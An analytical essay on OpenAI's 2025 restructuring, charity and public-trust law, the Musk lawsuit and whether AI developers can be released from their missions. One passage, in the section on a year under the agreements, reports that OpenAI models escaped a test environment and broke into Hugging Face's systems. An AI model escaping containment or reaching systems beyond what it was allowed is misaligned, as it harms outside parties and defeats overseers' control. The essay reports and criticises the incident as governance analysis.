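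The removal of "safely" from the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return may be the least important change, though it got the most attention. That statement describes what the charity does, but the certificate of incorporation sets its purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI. Moving away from openness and from freedom from financial pressure changed what OpenAI did much more than dropping the word. The department also says OpenAI had the AGI mission when it was incorporated in 2015, but the certificate filed that year does not mention AGI, and the board adopted the purpose that officials now protect later.

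### Investors with a ceiling

OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors, by Not For Private Gain's count. This was far too little for what it wanted to build. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that its 2020 language model GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

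In 2019 OpenAI's board created a company under the nonprofit that could take money from investors and give employees a stake. Each investor and employee could earn only up to a cap, which for the first investors was a hundred times what they had invested. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI says the nonprofit also received a stake, at a price based on an independent valuation, in exchange for the assets it transferred to the company.

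OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, which adopted the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI warned investors that it put this mission ahead of profit and might never make a profit. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), specialists in nonprofit law, concluded that the structure was designed to keep the charity's purposes first.

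The arrangement was reasonable under both charity law and the public trust doctrine. The nonprofit had sold a limited share of future profits to pay for its work and kept control, much as a state may grant parcels of lakebed for docks.

The arrangement was severely tested in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him, and he was back within a week. OpenAI later wrote that the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever", with new independent directors and better rules on conflicts of interest. But the board had used its most important legal power and could not make its decision last, because employees might have left. Charity law can stop a board from signing away control, but it does not protect the board from this kind of pressure.

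### The first plan

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed a new structure in which the for-profit's success would keep the nonprofit "well funded". The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. It would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

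OpenAI's main reason for changing its structure was money. It told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because it did not offer ordinary shares. Others had invested only on condition that the structure changed soon. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI first.

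The argument is serious, because control of a company that can no longer compete would be worth little to humanity. But a board could use it to justify almost any concession to investors. OpenAI had also accepted money on condition that it restructured, so some of the pressure to restructure came from its own agreements.

Critics objected to the nonprofit selling control of a leading AI company. In its open letter, Not For Private Gain argued that no amount of money would serve the charity's purpose as well. The plan closely resembles the one in *Queen of Angels*, in which a charity wanted to hand its main activity to a business and spend the proceeds on other good works. OpenAI could have replied that a charity that exists to make AGI benefit everyone does not have to run an AI company, whereas a hospital charity has to run a hospital. The 2015 certificate, which gave the nonprofit's purpose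 as funding research, would have supported that reply.

The letter also claimed that giving up control would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers. In Hohfeld's terms, this asserts a disability as well as a duty. But under a Delaware statute, a transfer is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it, although the attorney general can ask a court to stop unauthorised business. An objection is therefore most useful before a deal closes. Someone who waited until OpenAI had new shareholders would probably find, as the aunt's nephew might, that a court would protect the buyers who now held the property.

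Other groups appealed to the attorneys general. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked California to investigate whether OpenAI's business had taken over the nonprofit, and to dissolve the nonprofit if necessary. In April 2025, a coalition that included the San Francisco Foundation, which had once tried to loosen the terms of Beryl Buck's trust, argued that California law treats all of OpenAI's assets as held in charitable trust. OpenAI denied that it had breached any such trust.

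On May 5, 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

### What a public benefit corporation owes

The change did not satisfy Not For Private Gain, which pointed out in a follow-up letter that the directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put its mission first. Under Delaware law, they balance shareholders' financial interests, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company's conduct affects.

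Suppose a company could release a model now and earn $1 billion, or first spend six months on tests that would slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. The director of a charity has to ask which choice better serves the charity's purpose, and can count the $1 billion only as a means to that purpose. The director of a public benefit corporation can also give the money weight simply because shareholders want it. Both directors might decide to release the model now, but the corporation's director would not need to argue that doing so helps the public.

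Enforcement also differs. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation's directors for getting the balance wrong, and they normally need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares. Few would bring a suit that would reduce their own returns. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, and the attorney general does not represent them as she does a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI made a similar point about a rival, Elon Musk's xAI, when it told California that xAI was a public benefit corporation that "does not have a charitable mission".

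The restructured OpenAI has a mixture of these features:

| | Charity | Ordinary public benefit corporation | OpenAI's company since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must directors serve? | The charitable purpose | A balance of three interests | The same balance, but only the mission on safety and security |
| Who can hold them to it? | Mainly the attorney general | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Those shareholders, the Foundation (which can replace directors), and officials under their agreements |
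| Who can change the purpose? | The board, subject to the attorney general and the courts | The board and shareholders | The board and shareholders, with the Foundation's written approval |

### The October 2025 agreements

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft's share was roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI, and the other 47 percent went to current and former employees and investors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

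In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the profit caps. Under the old rules, once an early investor had earned a hundred times their money, every further dollar of their return would have gone to the nonprofit. Under the new rules, all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes, so the nonprofit gets about 26 cents of each dollar the company gains in value. It will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The exchange looks good for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but bad if it becomes as valuable as its founders once predicted, which is the case the caps were designed for.

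California and Delaware each agreed not to object, in exchange for a list of commitments. These are the most important ones in the California memorandum:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through special voting shares called Class N.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
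- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general twenty-one days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, or to a change in the company's mission.

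The safety commitment is the closest thing in the agreements to a charity's duty. But "safety and security" does not obviously include prices, advertising, or who shares in the wealth that AGI creates, all of which affect whether AGI benefits everyone. The rule excludes shareholders' interests as a reason in safety decisions, but OpenAI has long argued that commercial success advances the mission, so a director could still favour an early release because the revenue would pay for safer models later.

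None of these commitments disables the Foundation's board as *Illinois Central* disabled a legislature. According to the memorandum, the decision whether to give up the Class N shares, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the Foundation's. The Foundation can veto changes to the company's mission only while it holds those shares. It must notify the attorney general before agreeing to a change of control, but it does not need his approval. He would have three weeks to ask for more information and decide whether to go to court. The two sides can also end the memorandum at any time by written agreement, so a future attorney general and a future board could agree to drop it.

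The Foundation's duties as a charity would remain. The attorney general reserved all his rights, and the Foundation promised to carry out its purpose under its certificate. If the board gave its control away for nothing, the attorney general would have a strong case. If the board sold control at a fair price to someone with a plausible plan, the result would depend on how closely a court followed *Queen of Angels* and whether it applied California or Delaware law. The memorandum places the directors' duties under Delaware law.

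Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Both judgements are defensible, because the attorneys general preserved the charity's control, which the board had been ready to give up, but let the charity sell most of its claim to the profits.

### Musk goes to court

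Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sought more than the officials obtained. He sued in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a business. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and award up to $150 billion to a charitable trust.

A donor usually cannot enforce a charity's purpose after giving the money. Musk therefore had to show that his dealings with the other founders had created a trust on particular terms. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came without conditions. They also said he had wanted control of OpenAI himself and sued only after starting a competitor.

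On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes the dispute over dates. Musk had three years to bring the trust claim. He said the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019.

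The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk wrote on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No decision from that court had been reported by early December 2026.

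The verdict was that Musk had waited too long to sue. One of his lawyers called the time limit "technical", while OpenAI's lead lawyer called the verdict "substantive". But neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI was bound by a charitable trust on Musk's terms, or whether anyone had broken it, so the case sets no precedent on either question.

The defeat also shows how much depends on who sues. In *City of Berkeley*, California's judges revived public rights over land that the state had sold more than a century earlier. A donor to a charity, by contrast, may have three years to sue. California's attorney general has ten, but he had already agreed not to object to the restructuring that Musk wanted the court to undo.

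### A year under the agreements

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and not the company's. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has some power in practice, although he was describing his own work and the public does not know which models he meant or why the committee wanted to delay them.

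The committee's powers did not prevent a serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026), on June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the models crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

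Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. Its power to halt a release can't prevent harm that happens during testing. Its wider authority covers development, but its members are part-time directors who can act only on what they are told. The reviewers found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee monitor the company. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", although the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

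The review rates OpenAI as compliant, or presumably compliant, on most points of the agreements and "potentially noncompliant" on three: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. The reviewers campaigned against the restructuring, and several of their doubts rest on a lack of public information, which could hide either good or bad conduct. Their complaint about the overlap between the two boards is easier to check. OpenAI had a year to arrange for a second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. By September it had not named one, and two directors who joined in July sat on both boards.

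Those boards could soon come into conflict, because OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. The reviewers want OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contractual powers will survive the sale. New shareholders would also have reason to dislike the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. The reviewers ask whether OpenAI still stands by that promise.

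OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission when the review came out, and none appears to have followed by early December 2026. The memorandum sets no date beyond "at least annually", so OpenAI could dispute when the report is due. The delay matters because the annual report is OpenAI's main commitment to inform the public directly, and the charity exists for the public's benefit. Most of the other information OpenAI promised, such as notices of major changes and regular meetings, goes to officials.

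## Does the doctrine show that no one can release an AI lab from its mission?

The officials who settled with OpenAI in 2025 let its nonprofit give up most of its claim to future profits, and they could agree to further changes. Anyone who thinks they had no right to do this needs an argument from outside charity law. The public trust doctrine seems to offer one:

1. An AI developer with a mission of benefiting humanity holds something for humanity.
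2. Someone who holds a thing for others cannot release itself from the obligation. Only those others can do so, or a person with authority to act for all of them.
3. No official has authority to act for all of humanity.
4. Therefore neither the developer's board nor any official can release the developer from its mission.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, so the wording here is a reconstruction, but parts of it are in print. The April 2025 open letter Not For Private Gain asked two attorneys general to protect OpenAI's charitable trust by keeping the nonprofit in control. That request assumes that OpenAI holds something for humanity, but it also relies on the authority of the attorneys general, whom the third premise rules out. Latsonas mostly doubts that a duty to humanity can bind OpenAI at all.

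The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only release, which ends an obligation. In 1869 Illinois sold the lakebed without trying to end its obligation, and a developer's board could likewise sell its control and insist that the mission continues. To block that sale, a critic would also have to show that the developer can't carry out its mission without that control. Field made the equivalent argument about the harbour when he wrote that the state could perform its trust only by managing and controlling the property, but a critic would still have to prove it for an AI developer.

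### A developer is not a state

Field called Illinois's trust "governmental", and two of the four main arguments for his rule apply only to governments. The first is that a legislature may not give away its successors' discretion. A company's board may limit what later boards can do, and does so whenever it signs a ten-year lease. The second is Locke's argument that delegates cannot pass on a job the people gave them, which doesn't apply to OpenAI because humanity never appointed it.

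The other two arguments fit better. People not yet born cannot consent to what a developer does. Investors with billions of dollars at stake are much better organised than a public whose members each stand to lose a little.

In the Chicago case, though, the party that most resembles an AI developer is the railroad. Field objected that the Lake Front Act had put a company chartered to run trains in charge of a harbour for its own profit. A reader persuaded by this might conclude that no private company should control very powerful AI. That would support regulation or public ownership, but it gives no reason to treat the company as a trustee who must stay in charge.

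A defender can reply that the trustee need not be a state. The aunt who holds her nephew's house in trust is a private person, and she cannot end her duties just by announcing that she quits. Courts have even imposed public duties on private bodies, as New Jersey's did with the beach association at Bay Head.

This reply is good, but under it someone can still change the developer's obligation. If the obligation comes from ordinary trust and charity law, a court can redirect charitable property, and an attorney general can decide not to object. If the developer counts as a public institution instead, the reasoning of the Dartmouth College case gives the legislature more freedom to rewrite its mission.

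### What does the developer hold?

A mission is a purpose, which a board can pursue, neglect or drop but cannot transfer to a buyer. A rule against alienation therefore also needs an asset to apply to.

Latsonas takes the title of *The Punctilio of Humanity* from a famous New York case, *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928). Meinhard and Salmon had gone into business together to lease and develop a building. When the lease was about to run out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and better deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court made him share it. Judge Cardozo's opinion is full of lofty language about honour, but Meinhard could point to a particular lease that Salmon had taken, whereas a promise that AGI will benefit everyone contains nothing so definite.

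AGI itself might be the asset held in trust. In a follow-up letter in May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) objected that OpenAI's restructuring would abandon its commitment that AGI, once developed, would belong to the nonprofit for humanity's benefit. Of OpenAI's promises, this one most resembles a lakebed held in public trust. But a trust normally requires property that the trustee already has, and AGI did not yet exist when OpenAI made the promise.

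A trained model does exist, as a very large file of numbers, but it is still a poor analogue for a lakebed. A developer can give away a copy and keep the original, so it can lose control of a model while still possessing it. Newer models also replace it quickly, so requiring a developer to keep an obsolete one forever would protect very little.

The best candidate is a controlling shareholding. The shares are countable, only one party can hold them at a time, and whoever holds them chooses the directors. The OpenAI Foundation has its Class N shares. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that generally let it elect and remove a majority of the board. These shares carry no right to any profit, so their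 only value is the control they give.

Choosing a company's directors gives less control than running the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's remark that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form". Before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit managed the business through an entity it wholly owned. A shareholder can dismiss directors who put profit first, but the letter points out that their replacements will have the same legal duty to balance profit against the mission, and may feel obliged to decide the same way. The Foundation now has less control over the business than it used to, except in decisions on safety and security, where the 2025 agreements changed the directors' duty.

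OpenAI has not conceded that it holds anything on these terms. It refers only to a "purported charitable trust" (OpenAI, 2025), and no court has settled the point. The first premise is probably true of the nonprofit's property, including its votes, because the nonprofit dedicated that property to charity in its founding documents. The premise is much more doubtful when applied to the mission.

### A promise nobody had to make

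Illinois became a trustee by becoming a state, whereas OpenAI chose its mission. People often think they may give up an obligation they chose to take on.

An example from Latsonas shows what is right and wrong in that thought. A friend decides, without being asked, to cycle the length of Japan to raise money for a library that is about to close. Once people have donated, she cannot keep the money or spend it on something else, but she can stop cycling. The fact that she volunteered matters a great deal to whether she must continue, but it doesn't change what she must do with the money she has already collected.

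Charity law makes a similar distinction. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a charity needs a court's permission to change its purpose, at least for assets it has already devoted to the old one. That rule would not cover everything people want from an AI developer's mission, because much of it concerns future decisions about which models to build, what to charge for them and when to hold one back.

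Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, considers when a promise of this kind creates more than a moral expectation. Fiduciary duties arise when one party undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in another's interest, and the other reasonably relies on that undertaking. Lange argues that power over someone is not enough, since an employer has a great deal of power over an employee's life without being a fiduciary. A company can make such an undertaking through the design of its product, whatever its terms of service say. If it builds an assistant to give advice or companionship, invites people to confide in it, and keeps them coming back for months, Lange thinks the company owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

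OpenAI easily meets the requirement of an undertaking. Its Charter refers to a "fiduciary duty", and Latsonas quotes Sam Altman saying in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". Reliance is harder to show for humanity as a whole. Someone who has told ChatGPT about her marriage every week for a year has relied on the company, and perhaps so have the donors and the researchers who turned down other jobs to work there, but a farmer in Peru who has never heard of OpenAI has not. Lange's account is about individual users, because fiduciaries owe their duties to specific beneficiaries. It may give a developer strong obligations to its customers, but customers sometimes want things that are bad for everyone else.

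Defenders of a duty to humanity could say that people rely on the promise indirectly. If governments regulated AI less because the leading developers had promised to behave well, everyone's safety, including the farmer's, came to depend on those promises. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that some government did regulate less for that reason.

They could also say that reliance matters less in ethics than in law. A woman who promises a dying friend that she will look after his dog is still obliged to do so after he dies, although he will never find out whether she does. But the friend heard and accepted her promise, and humanity has had no way to accept OpenAI's.

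Someone who makes a voluntary commitment can also set the terms for ending or changing it. The founder of a private trust may reserve a power to revoke or amend it, and Anthropic's trust had such a power from early on. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time, as the company's technology becomes more powerful.

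The current terms are less clear. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's later filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

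If a developer announces at the start that shareholders or staff can loosen its mission for humanity, it has not promised that nobody can ever release it from that mission. The second premise therefore applies to it only with an exception, whereas Illinois had no chance to write an exception into its own trust. Critics may still dislike a mission that can be loosened this way.

### Resigning without releasing

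When no one has reserved the right to end the obligation, the second premise is the strongest part of the argument, because an obligation that a person can cancel at will is hardly an obligation.

But trustees can resign. If the aunt falls ill, she can hand the house to a new trustee, either under the trust's terms or with a court's help. Her duty to manage the house then ends, but the trust continues and the boy is no worse off.

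A developer could leave the field in the same way, if someone suitable took over. OpenAI's Charter includes a version of this idea, a promise to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2019 that the company's "goal isn't to be the ones to build it", as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

The second premise therefore protects the mission without guaranteeing any particular organisation control of it. Someone who wants to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control has to argue that the proposed successor would serve humanity worse. That will often be easy when the successor is a group of investors, and harder when it is another charity or a government.

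### Who could consent for humanity?

As a statement of law, the third premise is wrong, or at least misleading. Delaware's attorney general can speak in court for humanity, the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, and a court can authorise a new purpose after hearing from her. But the test for changing the purpose is demanding. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* argues that OpenAI would struggle to get a change past a judge, because making AGI benefit everyone is neither illegal nor impossible. A judge is also unlikely to call the purpose wasteful, which would require the charity to have more assets than it needed to pursue it. However, the attorney general never has to meet this test if she decides not to go to court.

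The premise is much stronger as a moral claim. Delaware's attorney general got her authority from the state's voters, not from a nurse in Nairobi. Benvenisti's theory that states are trustees of humanity would require the attorney general to consider the nurse's interests, but it would not make the attorney general the nurse's agent.

The premise that no official can speak for humanity doesn't prevent officials from enforcing the mission, because protecting someone's property requires less authority than giving it away. A passer-by may chase off a thief who is cutting the lock on a stranger's bicycle, but may not sell the bicycle, even at a good price. An attorney general could likewise hold a developer to its promise without having the power to waive it.

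The absence of a legislature is a more serious problem. Field wrote that the state could resume its trust "at any time", and his rule worked in Chicago because a new Illinois legislature wanted the harbour back. Humanity has no body that could vote to take back control of an AI developer. If Field's opinion means that such a transfer stands until someone revokes it, then the transfer is permanent. The lack of a legislature makes a valid release impossible, but it also rules out revocation, the remedy that made the doctrine useful.

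Even the deep seabed, which Mirasola (2024) compares to a public trust, needed a treaty and a new international authority to act on humanity's behalf. Until a similar institution exists for AI, a later board, a court, an attorney general or a national legislature has to fill that role, though each answers to only a small part of humanity.

### What if the mission is wrong?

Field wanted to keep decisions open. A mission that nobody can change would bind later boards, just as the 1869 grant would have bound later legislatures.

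OpenAI has already had reason to move away from its early aim of open-sourcing its technology. If that aim had been a firm promise from which no one could release the company, OpenAI might now have to publish models that help strangers break into computer systems. The change may have been right for such models, but it also suited OpenAI's interest in selling access to them, so outsiders had grounds to distrust its judgement about this.

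A mission may rest on a deeper mistake, such as the assumption that AGI can be built safely. If nobody could build it safely, the best way to serve humanity might be to stop, but a charity with a duty to build AGI could not stop without breaking that duty. OpenAI's purpose is broader, since its certificate, according to Bloomberg Law, names "conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research" as one way to pursue it.

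The usual remedy is to state the purpose in general terms and leave the choice of means open. OpenAI's current wording does this, and a judge could probably read it as allowing a halt. But Lawfare observes that so broad a mission could fit any number of activities, investments and structures. A court would therefore have little to enforce, but a purpose specific enough to enforce could turn out to be wrong.

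A board with a broad mission also has no need to seek a release from it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites experts who say that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, says that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A board that sincerely believes this can keep the mission's wording while gradually changing what it counts as a benefit. The four-step argument would not stop the board, because no one would have released the lab from its mission.

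### A licence, a sale and a new sentence

The questions that courts ask about lakebeds help to show how far the comparison goes. Suppose a nonprofit holds special shares that let it choose all the directors of an AI company, and consider three things it might do:

- (a) It has the company license a model that reads X-rays to a chain of hospitals for three years.
- (b) It sells the special shares to a group of investors for $40 billion and plans to spend the money on public health.
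- (c) It changes its mission from "AI that safely benefits humanity" to "AI that benefits humanity".

| Question | (a) Licence | (b) Sale of control | (c) New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it serve the original purpose? | Yes, directly | Only through what the money buys | It depends on how the board acts afterwards |
| Who gains? | Patients, the hospitals and the company | Mainly the investors | No one in particular |
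| How much control remains? | Nearly all | None | All |
| Can a later board reverse it? | Yes, when the licence ends | Only if the investors agree | Yes, by another vote |

Courts also ask whether the decision-maker considered the trust. A careful board could meet that requirement in all three cases by discussing the mission and keeping minutes.

The licence resembles a grant of a parcel of lakebed for a dock, because it puts the technology to the use the nonprofit exists to promote and the company keeps the model. But an exclusive, permanent licence covering every future model would be much more like a grant of the harbour.

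It also matters who the licensee is. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, published in the newsletter Obsolete in 2025, reports that OpenAI's nonprofit would exchange its economic interests in the old company for shares in the new one and access to its technology. The article interprets this as leaving the nonprofit with only a licence to technology it had once controlled. The equivalent in Chicago would have been Illinois selling the lakebed to the railroad and then asking the railroad for permission to use a pier.

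Selling control of the company resembles granting the railroad the whole harbour. Public health is a good cause, but the sale would serve it only indirectly, and Illinois judges refused to count indirect benefits when U.S. Steel promised jobs. The investors might promise to respect the mission, but the railroad and Loyola University also accepted conditions, and the courts did not uphold their grants. The sale would also end most public supervision. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general have authority over the nonprofit's board but not the company's. After the sale, they could check how the nonprofit spent its $40 billion but not how the company tested its next model.

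Two differences weaken the comparison. The nonprofit sold the power to choose directors, which is less than the full ownership the railroad claimed. Some courts would also give more weight to the price and the use of the proceeds, as Pennsylvania's did with its gas royalties. In those courts, a nonprofit that got full value and kept the money for the same purpose would have a respectable defence, though it would not under Field's rule.

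The line between selling a parcel and selling a harbour is clearer with shares than with acres. Suppose a nonprofit controls a company through 60 percent of its ordinary votes. It can sell shares carrying 9 percent of the votes and still outvote everyone else with 51 percent. If it then sells another 2 percent, it gives up control, even though this sale is smaller, because the other shareholders can now defeat it by voting together.

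OpenAI's special Class N shares make the distinction even clearer. *Not For Private Gain* (2026) values the Foundation's ordinary stake at close to $200 billion. The Foundation could sell a tenth of that stake for about $20 billion and keep every Class N share.

The public trust doctrine does not resolve the case of the new wording, because a rule about transfers can do little about a trustee who keeps the property but changes their mind about its purpose. The board gives nothing away and keeps all its power, and a later board can restore the old sentence. Under the courts' questions, the new wording therefore looks like the safest of the three, even though dropping the word "safely" could affect people's lives more than a sale to cautious investors would.

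Charity law is more useful here. A charity's legal purpose is in its certificate, but according to Lawfare, courts in California and Delaware may look at an organisation's other statements in disputes over whether it is following its articles. An attorney general could therefore quote the word "safely" from OpenAI's 2022 tax forms, which appear in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, against the board that deleted the word. The board could answer with Brockman's 2019 remark, so which side this kind of evidence helps depends on what each can quote.

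### Three possible conclusions

The argument does not establish that an attempt to release a developer from its mission would be legally void, which is one possible meaning of "no one can release" it. *Illinois Central* limits governments, and its holding may do no more than let a later legislature take the property back. Courts and attorneys general have a legal role in changing a charity's purpose. If a public benefit corporation has no charity above it, its only obligation to the mission may be a duty that shareholders can vote to remove.

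A more modest claim, that a developer cannot morally release itself from its mission, survives most of the objections. Private people have to keep their promises as much as states do, and a promise is binding even when it is made voluntarily. The claim is stronger because humanity has no legislature that the developer could ask to release it. The problem of reliance narrows the claim, because the obligation is clearest towards donors, employees and users who acted on the promise, and weaker towards people who have never heard of the company.

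The possibility that the mission is mistaken does not defeat the moral claim, because a person can be right to break a promise without being free of it. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but she still owes the friend a phone call and perhaps another lunch. Likewise, a developer that abandons part of its mission for good reasons is not released by its own change of mind. It owes the public an honest explanation and should make up for the loss where it can.

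A strict moral bar might discourage developers from promising anything. Companies can make promises that demand little of them. According to the Associated Press report, Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words were not legally binding. The public would not lose much if a strict bar led to fewer mottos of this kind. It would lose more if the bar deterred a developer willing to accept real limits but wanting some room to correct its mistakes.

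Under the third conclusion, control of the developer must stay recoverable, and any change to the mission must serve the original purpose and pass an outside review. Revocability comes from Field, the duty to reconsider from the Mono Lake case, and independent review from charity law. This approach does not require a mission to be property, and it lets a board correct a mistake if it can persuade a reviewer who has nothing to gain from the change.

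This is the strongest of the three, but as a proposal for people who write charters, contracts and statutes, since no court would impose all of it today. Not For Private Gain's letter of May 2025 suggested a way to do part of it. OpenAI would write a primary duty to the mission into the new company's certificate of incorporation. It would also either give the nonprofit strong powers, protected against amendment and dilution, or set up another enforcer as independent as the attorneys general. The October agreements gave the nonprofit some of those powers but let its board give them up.

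Investors will object that they cannot put billions into a company if someone else can take back control. The available evidence is mixed. According to the Obsolete article, the Japanese investor SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI with a right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed, so the structure clearly mattered to it. Yet when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank. Perhaps investors can accept recoverable control, or perhaps SoftBank had concluded that the nonprofit would never use it.

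The rule must also specify who may recover control. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, founders and employees can take power back from the trust meant to guard the mission. They could use this power to remove foolish trustees, but also good ones whose decisions cost the company money. The problem was less serious in Illinois, because the legislature that took back the harbour was accountable to the voters who used it. For an AI developer, the power to take back control should belong to someone who has a duty to the original purpose and no financial reason to ignore it. An attorney general comes closest to filling this role when a charity controls the developer. Other developers would have to create the role.
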